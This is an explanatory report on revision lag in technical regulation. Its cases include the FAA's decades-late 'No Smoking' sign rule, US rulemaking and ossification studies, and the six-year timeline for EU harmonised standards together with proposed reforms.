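# How fast technical rules are updated after the technology changes

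## What counts as updating a technical rule, and how the delay is measured

Technical rules turn a general legal duty into detailed requirements that an engineer can build to or an inspector can check, such as exposure limits, test methods, product standards, security requirements and numerical thresholds. Each rule rests on assumptions about the technology of its day. It goes out of date and needs revising when the technology changes or when new evidence reveals a hazard its drafters did not know about. Legal scholars have long studied how slowly these revisions happen in fields such as pollution control. The speed of revision is now a practical question for AI as well, because governments are writing technical rules for systems that change within months.

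Until October 2024, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety agency, required the "No Smoking" signs on airliners to have an off switch. The switch made sense when passengers could smoke for part of a flight. By 1990 the FAA had banned smoking on flights of two hours or less, but that year it combined its sign requirements into one section and extended the switch requirement to aircraft on which nobody could smoke. Those aircraft had previously needed only a placard. In 1992 a manufacturer asked to fit signs that stayed lit, and the FAA agreed that on the models in question they were as safe as a placard. Airlines still needed an exemption to fly such aircraft, and Delta obtained the first in 1995. A ban on smoking on all scheduled flights followed in June 2000, but the off switch remained compulsory. According to the FAA's account in the Federal Register (2024),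 the US government's daily journal of rules, the agency issued 57 exemptions over nearly 30 years, and until recently they usually lasted only two years.

In February 2024, United Airlines briefly could not use a handful of new Airbus planes because their no-smoking signs could not be switched off, according to Tobacco Reporter's *FAA* (2024). Gizmodo reported that United had held an exemption since 2020, but that it did not cover the new planes. That August, the FAA amended the rule to allow both signs that stay on and signs that can be switched off.

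This report counts a rule as updated only when its text is revised. By that measure, the FAA updated its rule in 2024, although it had granted exemptions in the 1990s. An exemption helps only the applicant who asks for it, for the aircraft it names, until it expires, while a revision changes the text for everyone. United's planes were grounded because no exemption covered them and the rule had not yet been revised. Some rules avoid revision by stating the condition they depend on. The FAA's rules for small aeroplanes and helicopters never had the problem, because they required a switch only where smoking was allowed.

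### Where the technical detail sits

How hard a technical rule is to revise depends largely on which kind of document contains the detail. Only the legislature can change a statute, which means Congress in the United States, or Parliament and the Council acting together in the EU. A statute is therefore usually the worst place for a number that will change. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) describes a case in which Congress tied clean-air requirements to an ozone standard without allowing for changes in that standard, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep upgrading it.

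Legislatures therefore delegate much of the detail. In the United States, agencies write regulations. In the EU, the European Commission adopts delegated acts, which supplement or amend non-essential parts of a law, and implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying one. For an implementing act, the Commission must usually consult a committee with a member from every EU country, and the public gets four weeks to comment before the committee votes, as the European Commission's *Implementing acts* explains. If the committee blocks a draft, the Commission can submit a revised one within two months or go to an appeal committee within one month. Where the law allows it, the Commission can also adopt an urgent implementing act first and consult the committee within 14 days afterwards, but such an act normally lapses after six months, according to the Council of the EU.

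Much of the engineering detail in EU product law sits at a still lower level, in harmonised standards. These are European standards written at the Commission's request by one of three private or semi-private bodies (CEN, Cenelec and ETSI). *Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* sets out the procedure. The Commission sends a request with a deadline, and the standards body has a month to accept or refuse it. If the body accepts, its members draft the standard by consensus. If the result meets the legal requirements it aims to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. This publication, known as citation, gives the standard its legal effect. Following the standard remains voluntary, but a manufacturer that does so gains a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the product meets the requirements the standard covers.

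This division of labour affects how quickly standards are updated. Only representatives of the national standards bodies decide whether to adopt, revise or withdraw a standard. If a member state or the European Parliament objects that a standard is inadequate, the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation and ask for a revision, but it cannot rewrite the text. It can remove a bad standard's legal effect, but it can put something in its place only if the law in question lets it adopt common specifications, which are technical requirements of its own.

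Guidance is the lowest level. It is a regulator's published statement of how it reads a rule or what evidence it expects, and the regulator can usually change it alone. *Emerging Science, Adaptive Regulation, and the Problem of Rulemaking Ruts* (Blais and Wagner, 2008) explains that guidance skips the public input that gives a regulation its legitimacy and some of its accuracy. Because guidance lacks the force of law, it also changes behaviour less and costs more to enforce. A fast change to guidance still counts as an update, but a weaker one than the same change to a regulation.

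### The steps of a delegated act

The Commission's power to adopt a delegated act comes from a clause in the parent law, written years before the act is drafted. The clause must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. Some clauses are very narrow, such as the one in the standardisation regulation that lets the Commission adapt the criteria stakeholder organisations must meet to receive EU funding, but not create or abolish a criterion. Parliament or Council can revoke the power at any time. If an outdated detail falls outside the clause, the Commission has to propose new legislation.

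Under the clause, Commission staff write a draft and consult experts from every member state. A 2016 agreement between the three institutions, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2015)216* (2016), requires the Commission to give those experts another chance to respond whenever the substance of the draft changes. The public normally has four weeks to comment. The agreement sets no time limit for drafting.

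The Commission then adopts the act and sends it to Parliament and Council. In principle, they have two months to object, and either can extend the period by another two. The period begins only when both have received the text in every official language, and the Commission may not send acts between 22 December and 6 January or between 15 July and 20 August. An act that is ready on 16 July therefore goes out on 21 August at the earliest, and the objection period ends in late October, or in late December if Parliament or Council extends it. The period can also end early if both declare that they will not object. The act is then published in the Official Journal, enters into force, and applies from the date it sets.

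Under an urgency procedure, the act takes effect at once, but the Commission must repeal it if Parliament or the Council objects. The parent law must provide for this procedure, and the 2016 agreement reserves it for exceptional cases, such as those involving security, safety or health.

The four weeks for comments and two to four months for objections total three to five months. If a delegated act takes three years, most of that time goes to drafting, consultation and translation, so shortening the objection period would barely reduce the delay.

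### Notice and comment

The American equivalent is notice and comment. The agency drafts a proposed rule and any analyses other laws require, such as of the effect on small businesses. The Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, also reviews major proposals. The agency publishes the proposal, takes comments from anyone, and answers the significant ones when it publishes the final rule. The rule normally takes effect no sooner than 30 days later, or 60 days if it is a "major" one. Opponents can then sue, and a court will examine whether the agency considered all the relevant factors. Blais and Wagner report that agencies gather more data and write longer justifications because they expect this scrutiny.

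An agency can skip the proposal if it finds "good cause", meaning that notice and comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or against the public interest. The FAA did so for its "No Smoking" signs, using a variant called a direct final rule. It published the final text on 23 August 2024, invited comments until 23 September, and said it would announce any adverse comment before the rule took effect and could withdraw the rule. The FAA's *Modernization of Passenger Information Requirements Relating to "No Smoking" Sign Illumination* (2024) describes the three comments received: an airline association supported the rule, one member of the public wanted the signs removed altogether, and another suggested that the agency use the same method wherever exemptions accumulate. The rule took effect on 22 October, 60 days after publication.

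The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal advisory body, recommended expedited procedures for uncontroversial rules in August 1995, the year of Delta's exemption. The lack of a quick procedure was therefore probably not what held the FAA up for the next three decades.

### Revision lag and its parts

Revision lag is the time from a known change in technology or evidence to the date the revised rule applies. It has three parts: the starting delay, from the change until somebody formally begins a revision; the making time, from then until adoption; and the transition period, from adoption until the revised rule applies. The table compares the FAA's signs with a hypothetical exposure limit for which every date is known.

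| | "No Smoking" signs | Invented exposure limit |
|---|---|---|
| Change known | 1992 (or 1995, or June 2000) | March 2015 |
| Revision formally begins | no published date | March 2019 |
| New rule adopted | August 2024 | September 2020 |
| New rule applies | October 2024 | September 2022 |
| Starting delay | unknown | 4 years |
| Making time | unknown | 1½ years |
| Transition period | 60 days | 2 years |
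| Revision lag | about 32 years (or 29, or 24) | 7½ years |

Real cases are seldom as clear-cut as the right-hand column suggests. For the signs, the delay changes by eight years depending on when one says the FAA "knew". The 2024 amendment only added an option that the FAA had already accepted as safe on particular aircraft in 1992, so 1992 is arguably the better starting date. The more obvious choice is 2000, when the smoking ban removed the general reason for the switch. Without a date for the start of drafting, one also can't tell how much of the delay was neglect and how much was work on the amendment.

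Delegated acts cause a smaller measurement problem. The Commission adopts the act before Parliament and Council examine it, so their objection period falls in the transition period, whereas an American agency deals with comments before adoption. Comparing only the time taken to make rules would therefore understate the EU's delay by two to four months.

### What published averages leave out

Averages for "how long a rule takes" mostly measure only part of the lag, and different authors choose different parts. Suppose the agency in the invented example published its proposal in September 2019. The revision then took one year from proposal to adoption, a year and a half from the formal start to adoption, and three and a half years from the formal start to application. All three figures are correct, but they leave out the four years in which nothing happened. An average for harmonised standards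 that starts at the Commission's request similarly leaves out the time the Commission took to make that request.

A worse problem is that an average of completed revisions leaves out the outdated rules that have not been revised. Suppose ten rules all went out of date ten years ago, and the agency revised four of them after two years each and never revised the other six. The published average lag is two years, but the median for all ten is at least ten years and still growing. Statisticians call the six unrevised cases censored, because their lag is known only to exceed the time observed so far. An agency can even improve its average by no longer attempting difficult revisions.

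This matters because agencies may not revise most of the rules that need it. Blais and Wagner argue that US agencies have little incentive or capacity to revise pollution standards as science advances. Sceptics may well be right that agencies still produce plenty of rules, but a count of those rules doesn't show how many old ones were never reopened. Some revisions also fail after adoption. Blais and Wagner cite a finding that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, sent agency rules back 61 times between 1985 and 1995, so even an adoption date may not mark the end of the work.

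A sounder method is to list the rules in force on some date and track all of them, whether or not they are revised. The risk is treating every old rule as late. A limit that nobody has changed in 30 years may still be right. A rule lags only if something identifiable has changed, and the researcher has to specify what changed.

### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

The general claim behind all this is the "pacing problem", which the legal scholar Gary Marchant set out in a chapter of the 2011 book. He argues that science and technology are speeding up, while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower in recent decades. His evidence for the speedup includes the exponential growth of computing power and DNA sequencing. Marchant and colleagues propose many remedies, including quicker rulemaking, sunset clauses, compulsory periodic reviews, and rules that state principles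 instead of detailed prescriptions.

A rule can fall out of date even when no fast-moving technology is involved. The FAA's switch requirement became outdated because smoking policy changed, and the rule was still decades late. Rapid technological growth also does not by itself make a rule obsolete. Computing power can double several times without affecting a rule that does not depend on it, while a threshold written in units of computing power may fail after one doubling.

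The main argument against updating rules quickly comes from David Collingridge, a British historian of science who wrote about the control of technology around 1980. He argued that early in a technology's life, regulators could change its course but do not know what harm it will do. Later they know, but firms and users have built around the technology, so by then, in words quoted in Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012), "change has become expensive, difficult and time consuming". A late rule may fit the technology poorly, but an early one may rest on a misunderstanding of it, and the industry may then build around the mistake.

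Some new technologies have been regulated well, which would be impossible if the dilemma held strictly. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, finds that control has worked best where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar. For example, a poorly understood factory process may emit a well-understood pollutant. Control has been harder where the causal mechanism was new, where the risk depended on how people would respond, or where the technology was a broad and loosely defined capability. Even the successful controls, such as those on car exhaust, mostly came late, and the article counts them as successes only if the damage in the meantime was neither sudden nor irreversible.

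Collingridge's argument justifies only some delays. Revision lag begins when a change is known, so it mostly excludes the years of real ignorance. But regulators may know that a rule is wrong before they know what should replace it, and they may spend part of a long starting delay or making time finding out. The FAA had little to find out about the "No Smoking" signs. It had a solution for the first aircraft in 1992, then kept approving the same solution, one application at a time, for three decades.

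## How often three US agencies revised 183 rules

In *Dynamic Rulemaking* (2017), Wendy Wagner, West and two colleagues followed 183 rules at three US agencies and found that the agencies had revised 73% of them at least once, often several times. Nine years earlier, in work on pollution standards, Blais and Wagner had argued that US agencies have little incentive to go back to old rules. The FAA's long delay over its "No Smoking" signs fits that argument.

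The researchers picked four regulatory programmes and examined every rule in each. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) runs two of them. One limits toxic air pollution industry by industry, and the other requires manufacturers to test particular chemicals for toxicity. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs the third, which protects workers from hazards such as unsafe scaffolding and asbestos. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the fourth, which covers television and low-power radio.

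| Programme | Original rules | Revised at least once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA air toxics | 81 | 67 | 83% |
| EPA chemical testing | 21 | 21 | 100% |
| OSHA workplace safety | 40 | 22 | 55% |
| FCC broadcasting | 41 | 23 | 56% |
| All four | 183 | 133 | 73% |

Tracing the revisions was laborious because no official system reliably links a US rule to its later amendments. Each section of the Code of Federal Regulations, the compiled text of US rules, ends with a list of the Federal Register notices that produced it. For OSHA and the FCC, the researchers started from those notices and searched for later final rules that changed them. For the EPA, they used the agency's own records. They went back only to the mid-1970s, so many of the "original" OSHA and FCC rules were themselves revisions of older rules, and the 73% figure may be too low.

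Wagner and colleagues counted 462 revisions in total, about 2.5 for every original rule. Their separate totals for the four programmes add up to 573, including 344 in air toxics, so the exact number is uncertain, but the 73% figure does not depend on it. The revisions also varied greatly in size. OSHA left nearly half its rules alone, but it made 189 changes to one of the others, and the published revisions ran to 361 pages.

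### How agencies avoid the full procedure

By law, an agency must use the same notice and comment procedure to amend a rule as to make one, unless an exception applies. Only about a third of the revisions went through that procedure. For another quarter, the agency took comments after publication or heard from affected parties through petitions and informal contacts.

The main exception is good cause. Few of the revisions seem to have been emergencies, so agencies mostly had to argue that public comment was "unnecessary". Congress meant that word to cover minor or technical amendments in which the public has little interest. An agency that uses the exception can save far more time than the comment period alone, because it often also avoids lengthy analysis, White House review and any serious risk of a lawsuit. Courts have applied the exception loosely and inconsistently. For example, only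 some courts give an agency credit for taking comments after publication. Government auditors cited by Wagner and colleagues found that between 2003 and 2010 agencies published about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without a prior proposal.

Corrections were the second most common type of revision, and many fixed only misprints. In August 1989, OSHA changed an "of" to an "or" in a table heading in its formaldehyde standard. Two months later it replaced a "should" with a "shall" in its rules on lift-slab construction, in which builders cast concrete floors at ground level and jack them up into position. OSHA had written separate rules for this method after a building collapsed during construction. The agency argued that comment on the change was unnecessary because it never writes regulations with "should" and the word was a slip. OSHA may well have intended "shall" all along, but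 the correction apparently turned a recommendation into a legal duty, and employers had no formal chance to comment first.

A direct final rule, the method the FAA used for its signs, gives objectors more power because a single adverse comment can be enough to stop it. The EPA used this method for more than a fifth of its air toxics revisions. In October 1999 it withdrew one such rule, on solvent cleaning, after two adverse comments from industry. The agency sometimes published an ordinary proposal at the same time as the direct final rule, so that if it had to withdraw the rule, it could take the proposal through notice and comment instead of starting again.

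In the chemical testing programme, the EPA mostly negotiated changes directly with the manufacturers. A company would ask for a different test method or a later deadline, and the agency would agree by letter. It then published the changes in an annual batch of "technical amendments", often after the company had already acted on them. These consent orders made up nearly three-quarters of the programme's revisions. They let the EPA adjust a test method with little formality, but outsiders could barely follow the changes because the agency often printed only the altered words. A reader could learn that it had approved a single six-hour exposure for a test on mice, but not what the rule had required before or why it had changed. The EPA amended one rule, on a family of industrial chemicals called fluoroalkenes, five times in six years without notice and comment. Each change looked minor, but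 Wagner and colleagues judged the combined effect significant.

In April 2025, in a memorandum called *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations*, President Trump told agencies to repeal plainly unlawful rules without notice and comment wherever the good cause exception allowed it. Repealing a whole rule goes far beyond the minor amendments Congress had in mind, so agencies will probably need to argue instead that comment would be impracticable or against the public interest. Repeal is also a poor substitute for an update if the hazard remains, since it removes the old requirement without supplying a new one.

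### Why frequent revision is compatible with long delays

Wagner and colleagues studied whether agencies revise their rules, not how promptly. Their coders recorded the date of each revision, but the appendix doesn't list the intervals between original rules and revisions. The coders also didn't record when the technology or evidence behind a rule had changed. A rule could therefore count as heavily revised even if it had been out of date for 20 years before receiving three small corrections the next year.

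Some revisions made the delay longer, because the count includes stays and extensions, which postpone the date by which companies must comply. Three-quarters of the revisions to chemical testing rules gave companies more time, as did almost a third of OSHA's revisions. OSHA postponed the part of its formaldehyde standard on informing workers about hazards eight times in three years while it argued with the White House over paperwork. It held back part of its asbestos standard for six years while it waited for further research.

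Agencies usually named no outside prompt for a revision, but when they did, the most common was pressure from interest groups, through letters or formal petitions. Official reviews of old rules seem to have prompted fewer than 1% of the revisions, even though the Regulatory Flexibility Act has required such reviews since 1980. Every ten years, agencies must review rules that significantly affect many small businesses and consider how much technology has changed since the last review.

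A company has good reason to complain about a rule that costs it money without any benefit. The people the rule protects are usually less organised, and they may not know that new evidence calls for a stricter one. Wagner and colleagues therefore suspect that informal revision works badly where new knowledge or technology should make a rule stricter. This partly reconciles the 73% figure with the earlier argument about pollution standards. An agency can amend a rule's deadlines, definitions and test methods for decades without changing the limit itself.

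Agencies do sometimes adapt to new technology, but not always quickly. In 1970 the FCC restricted the big television networks' control over syndicated shows, which producers sell to individual stations. The restriction made less sense as cable and satellite television brought more competition. The FCC tried a compromise in 1991, lost in court in 1992, and repealed nearly all of the restriction in 1993. Like the FAA with its 57 exemptions, the Mine Safety and Health Administration granted 52 exceptions to standards that did not allow high-voltage continuous mining machines. It did not write a rule for these machines until 2010.

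### The ossification dispute

Agencies may prefer small, informal revisions because the full procedure has become too slow. Legal scholars call this slowing "ossification". Thomas McGarity, one of Wagner's co-authors, set out the classic argument that it was happening in 1992. On this account, the courts, the White House and Congress had each added demands on agencies by the mid-1970s, and as a result agencies now take years to make important rules or avoid making them. Courts in particular began to take a "hard look" at an agency's reasoning.

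Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, checked this against 2,718 final rules that the Department of the Interior issued between 1950 and 1990. The department regulates matters such as endangered species, grazing, mining and national parks. The share of rules that it finished within a year of proposing them fell from about 90% to 65% after 1975. But it still finished about 90% within two years, and less than 1% of all the rules took five years or more. After 1975 it also issued about 50% more rules per year than before, and it turned 88% of proposals into final rules, compared with 89% earlier. Yackee and Yackee concluded that the evidence for serious or widespread ossification was weak.

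They also suggest that the extra time may have had some benefit. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency had begun to answer public comments that it would once have dismissed in a sentence. They also cite a finding that, after losing in the D.C. Circuit, agencies eventually saved all or part of their policy in 56 of the 61 cases that the court sent back.

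Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that they had tested the wrong claim, and admitted that he and others had encouraged the mistake by stating the thesis too broadly. In his view, ossification affects only controversial, high-stakes rules. These are roughly the hundred or so "economically significant" rules a year, mainly those with an effect of at least $100 million on the economy. Most rules are quick and uncontroversial, so an average across all of one department's rules would hide the problem. He also rejects 1975 as a dividing line, because courts had been burdening agencies since the 1960s and the Supreme Court removed some of those burdens in 1973 and 1978.

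Pierce's most important objection is that the measurement starts too late. Courts may strike down a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow, so an agency has to do most of its work before it proposes anything. In 2011, Wagner and two other colleagues examined 90 EPA air toxics standards and found that the agency spent an average of four years on a standard before proposing it and a year and a half afterwards.

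Pierce goes too far when he applies the same ratio to the Interior Department and infers that rules finished within two years of the proposal really took six to eight. A pollution standard for a whole industry surely needs more preparation than a typical rule about a national park, and by his own account most rules are not ossified. But he is right that the timings omit the years before the proposal, and Yackee and Yackee concede this. They add that agencies may have moved work into that period to protect themselves in court, in which case part of the slowdown would be missing from their data. They also excluded proposals that never became rules, roughly one in eight, so their timings have the problem of censored cases as well.

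Evidence from the air toxics programme partly supports both sides. The EPA took about five and a half years to make a standard, yet it later revised more than four-fifths of the standards in the 2017 count. An agency can be slow to make a rule and still amend it often, especially if it can skip most of the procedure for amendments.

### Starting the clock earlier

Other researchers measure from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, a twice-yearly list of rules that federal agencies are working on. Analysts writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, did this for 361 major rules from 2005 to 2014. The median time from first listing to final publication was 401 days. Nearly half the rules took less than a year, but 40 took more than five years, and six of those took more than ten. OSHA's four rules took a decade on average. Excluding the 22 rules that agencies published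 without a proposal and before listing them raises the median to 440 days.

*Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), by the consumer group Public Citizen, used the same official list but found that rules took much longer. Economically significant rules took 2.4 years on average, and those finished in 2015 took 3.4. The Cato analysts think agencies face too few barriers, while Public Citizen wants quicker protection, and each chose a measure that suits its case. Neither figure need be wrong, because a few ten-year rules raise a mean but barely affect a median. The American Action Forum, another critic of regulation, objected that Public Citizen had dropped rules finished well before their first listing, which removed some of the fastest. Yearly averages also rise when an agency completes its oldest pending rules.

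Formal White House review accounts for little of this time. In the five years that Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* examined, the review took between 3% and 9% of the total time for economically significant rules. According to The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012), a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules found barely any link between White House review and how long a rulemaking took. Agencies may still spend months preparing for the review, which neither finding would reflect.

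The Unified Agenda also omits some early work, since an agency can start on a rule before listing it. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that the most important Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules between 2000 and 2012 took a median of 7.3 years when researchers included the pre-rule phase.

| Rules | Clock starts | Time to final rule | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior Department, 1976–1990 (Yackee and Yackee) | Proposal | 65% within a year, about 90% within two | Work before the proposal; abandoned proposals |
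| Major rules, 2005–2014 (Cato Institute) | First listing | Median 401 days | Work before the listing; unfinished rules |
| Economically significant rules (Public Citizen) | First listing | Mean 2.4 years | The same, plus rules finished well before listing |
| EPA air toxics standards (Pierce) | Start of work | Mean about 5½ years | Delay before work began |
| Most important FDA rules, 2000–2012 (Medical Xpress) | Pre-rule phase | Median 7.3 years | Delay before work began |

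None of these figures includes the delay before an agency starts work on a rule, and procedure may have little to do with that delay. Low priority can slow a rule even after work has begun. For example, the FDA set out in 1959 to decide how many peanuts peanut butter must contain. The agency chose a formal hearing, which produced a transcript of nearly 8,000 pages, and the matter ended in court in 1970. But a legal scholar whom Yackee and Yackee cite blamed much of the delay on officials who did not think the question was important.

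## European harmonised standards: six years from request to legal effect

In 2024, the average harmonised standard took 6.1 years from when European Commission staff began preparing the request to when the Official Journal published the reference. This Commission figure covers more of the delay than most of the American averages do, but it leaves out any delay before work on the request began.

### One standard from request to citation

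Suppose the Commission begins work in January 2020 on a request for a new standard for brakes on builders' hoists, and every stage takes the average time. Its staff draft the request, consult the standards bodies and other interested groups, and put the text to a committee of member states. The Commission adopts the request in September 2021, and CEN, the European standards body that deals with machinery, accepts it a month later. CEN cannot start drafting before then, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*.

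CEN gives the work to a technical committee, to which the national standards bodies send delegations. A few engineers, whose employers usually pay for their time, write most of the text. The national bodies comment and vote on the draft, then normally vote again on the final version after the committee has dealt with the comments. Consultants working for the Commission, known as HAS (harmonised standards) consultants, check the drafts against the request and the law, and a bad report usually means another round of rewriting. Under CEN's procedures, the national bodies have four weeks after approval to translate the text.

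CEN finishes the hoist standard in late 2024 and submits it to the Commission in early 2025. The Commission takes 11 months to assess and cite it, so the standard gains legal effect in early 2026, six years after the work began.

A hoist maker could buy and follow the standard from late 2024, but would get no presumption of conformity until the citation appeared. The same applies to the first standard supporting the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of connected products. That standard was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

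A firm that can't wait for a standard may show another way that its product meets the law's general requirements. *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Kommerskollegium, Sweden's national trade board, explains that for some products this means paying an outside body for a costly assessment. A firm that designs to a standard before it is cited also risks the Commission restricting or refusing the citation. Manufacturers of radio equipment, medical devices and AI systems have all faced late standards.

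### Where the six years go

The Council of the EU's *Towards a future-proof EU Standardisation Regulation* (2025), a set of slides shown to national officials, breaks the average down by stage. It also gives low and high estimates for the period before the current regulation, which has applied since January 2013.

| Stage | Who is responsible | Before 2013 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing and adopting the request | Commission | 0.8–1 year | 1.7 years |
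| Accepting the request | Standards bodies | 0.4 years | 0.1 years |
| Drafting and voting | Standards bodies, with HAS consultants | 2.9–5 years | 3.1 years |
| Offering the finished standard | Standards bodies | 5.4 years | 0.3 years |
| Citation | Commission | not available | 0.9 years |
| Total | | 9.5–11.8 years | 6.1 years |

Nearly all the improvement came from the standards bodies sending finished standards to the Commission sooner, which used to take more than five years and now takes about three months. Drafting time is near the bottom of its earlier range, so drafting may not have become any quicker. Preparing a request takes almost twice as long as before. The old totals leave out the time taken for citation, so the overall improvement was probably larger than the table shows. Most of the time saved was time that finished standards spent waiting, and little of that waiting is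 left to cut.

CEN and CENELEC, its sister body for electrical products, report drafting times that are not quite consistent with the Commission's. They give 3.1 years for standards that originate in Europe and 4.4 years for standards based on the work of ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies. An average over both kinds should be higher than 3.1 years, but the Commission gives 3.1 years for drafting as a whole. It may have counted few international standards or measured from slightly different points. CEN and CENELEC also report 1.7 years for the request and 1.2 years for offering and citation. With 3.1 years of drafting, the total is 6.0 years, which excludes the month for accepting the request.

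Drafting time affects the total far more than the missing month does. A standard based on international work takes 4.4 years to draft and about 7.4 years in total. In March 2026, speakers at a European Parliament committee's discussion with Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission vice-president in charge of industry, referred to an average of eight years. CEN and CENELEC object that this does not represent most standards today. They are right about the average, but eight years is close to the total for standards based on international work.

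Most harmonised standards now cited in the Official Journal are more than five years old, according to the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025). There are more than 3,600 harmonised standards. Many of the old ones may still be good, since some products, such as ladders, change little in a decade. Age is more worrying in fields that do change, because it doesn't include the years spent producing the standard. If CEN finished a standard five years ago at today's average pace, the Commission began preparing the request about ten years ago. The evaluation concludes that the system struggles to deliver in emerging areas of technology.

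The average also leaves out censored cases, here the drafts that committees abandoned or that are still going through repeated checks.

### Why the Commission checks standards it did not write

Much of the present checking goes back to a dispute over a youth centre in Dublin. James Elliott Construction built it using crushed stone from a supplier called Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked. The builder blamed pyrite in the stone, a mineral that can swell as it reacts with air and moisture, and sued for breach of contract. The case depended partly on a harmonised standard for such stone, and Ireland's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether it had the power to interpret a text that a private body had written.

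In October 2016 the Court ruled that a harmonised standard is part of EU law because, although a private body drafts it, the Commission requests it, supervises the work and gives it legal effect by citing it. The ruling did not make standards compulsory, and the Court held that the standard on crushed stone did not bind the Irish courts when they decided what the contract required. But the judgment made it much harder for the Commission to disclaim responsibility for a standard's content. In the following years the Commission added checks and more formal adoption steps. In its evaluation, the Commission attributes these to the Court's case law and calls them necessary, but admits that they have made the process more burdensome.

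The checks matter because products that follow a cited standard are presumed to conform to the law. If the hoist standard omitted a way brakes can fail, a manufacturer could sell dangerous hoists across the EU and still benefit from that presumption. Industry supplies most of the expertise for drafting, and the evaluation found that small firms and civil society groups often have limited influence and lack the resources to take part effectively. A check by someone who answers to a public authority gives some protection against a standard that favours the companies that wrote it.

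ANEC (2025), which represents consumers in standardisation, wants the law to state explicitly that the Commission has final responsibility for standards' compliance with EU law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights. ANEC considers that the Commission already has this responsibility in practice, with the consultants' help.

Checking standards less before citing them would work only if the Commission could correct mistakes quickly afterwards. The evaluation describes the system of formal objections to harmonised standards as too long, cumbersome and inefficient. As long as a bad standard is hard to remove, there is a good case for a slow check before citation.

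A second judgment, in March 2024, has caused a different kind of delay. The Court ruled on public access to four harmonised standards, and the principle that people must have free access to the law now extends to standards that form part of it. ISO and IEC hold copyright in their standards and sell them. Between March 2024 and Kommerskollegium's brief, written before the reform, the standards bodies offered no ISO- or IEC-based standards for citation. The obstacle seems to be who pays for free access, so better drafting or quicker consultants would not release these standards.

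### How much of the delay comes from harmonisation

CEN and CENELEC argue that harmonised standards take a long time mainly because of the extra procedures they require, namely the consultants' checks, the Commission's quality reviews and citation. As evidence, they compare harmonised standards with ordinary European standards, which go through a similar drafting process without the consultants.

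| Origin of the text | Ordinary standard | Harmonised standard | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| European | 2.58 years | 3.06 years | 0.48 years |
| Based on ISO or IEC work | 2.66 years | 4.44 years | 1.78 years |

For standards of European origin, harmonisation adds about six months to the drafting, which is too little for the consultants to be the main cause of the delay. CEN and CENELEC's argument works better for the process as a whole. A harmonised standard takes 6.1 years, compared with 2.6 for an ordinary one of European origin, and about three of the extra three and a half years fall outside drafting. The largest part of those three years is the 1.7 years the Commission spends on the request, which CEN and CENELEC don't mention in the conclusion they draw from this comparison. BusinessEurope (2026), the employers' federation, also thinks the process could become significantly more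 efficient at its two ends, the request and the citation.

The gap is much wider for international texts. An international text can often become an ordinary European standard unchanged, but a harmonised standard has to meet European legal requirements that the international committee may never have considered. Some of the extra 1.8 years is therefore probably spent on rewriting rather than on waiting for a consultant.

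Both comparisons may overstate how much time the checks add. The Commission tends to request standards where safety or another public interest is at stake, and experts and their employers are most likely to disagree on those subjects. Harmonised standards might take longer to agree even if nobody checked them.

The Commission's evaluation attributes the delays to a wider range of causes: procedural hurdles, recurrent quality problems in drafts, the growing number of laws that need standards, poor coordination, too little use of digital tools and an ageing population of technical experts. On the quality of drafts, CEN and the Commission may be explaining the same delay differently. If a consultant rejects the hoist draft and the committee spends four months repairing it, CEN can attribute those months to the check and the Commission can attribute them to the draft. Which of them is right depends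 on whether the defect was real. Average durations don't show this, so someone would have to review the rejections to see how many were justified.

The evaluation's argument about incentives is more speculative. The standards bodies have good reason to want the work, because a standard with legal effect is valuable. But they cannot lose it to a faster competitor, because the Commission may send requests only to CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the body for telecoms. The evaluation says only that they "may lack an incentive" to speed up. Its finding that they lag behind other standards organisations in using digital tools gives this some support. But they cut the time for offering a finished standard from years to months while holding the same exclusive position. Their drafting also depends on experts who work for someone else, and competition between standards bodies would not obviously give those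 experts more free time.

CEN and CENELEC estimate that they account for about half of the total time, which is roughly right for European texts. The Commission's stages look easier to shorten because preparing a request or publishing a citation doesn't require engineers from dozens of countries to agree. The Commission had already cut citation time from 0.9 to 0.7 years by 2026. In 2025 the standards bodies began offering standards as soon as they published them instead of in quarterly batches. But even if every step specific to harmonisation disappeared, ordinary drafting would still take about 2.6 years.

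### The Commission's proposal to reach four years

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a regulation to replace the 2012 one. It estimates that the measures would together cut the average time from six years to four, according to *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (EUbusiness, 2026). *Norme tecniche per le imprese, la proposta di regolamento* (Bonini, 2026) puts the expected savings at €300 million a year.

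The proposal sets clearer deadlines for the standards the Commission requests. It also makes more use, under certain conditions, of technical specifications from outside the European system, and lets other standards organisations contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised. Manufacturers could use interim outputs to support a claim of conformity while the full standard is being prepared. If standards do not arrive, the Commission could use common specifications instead.

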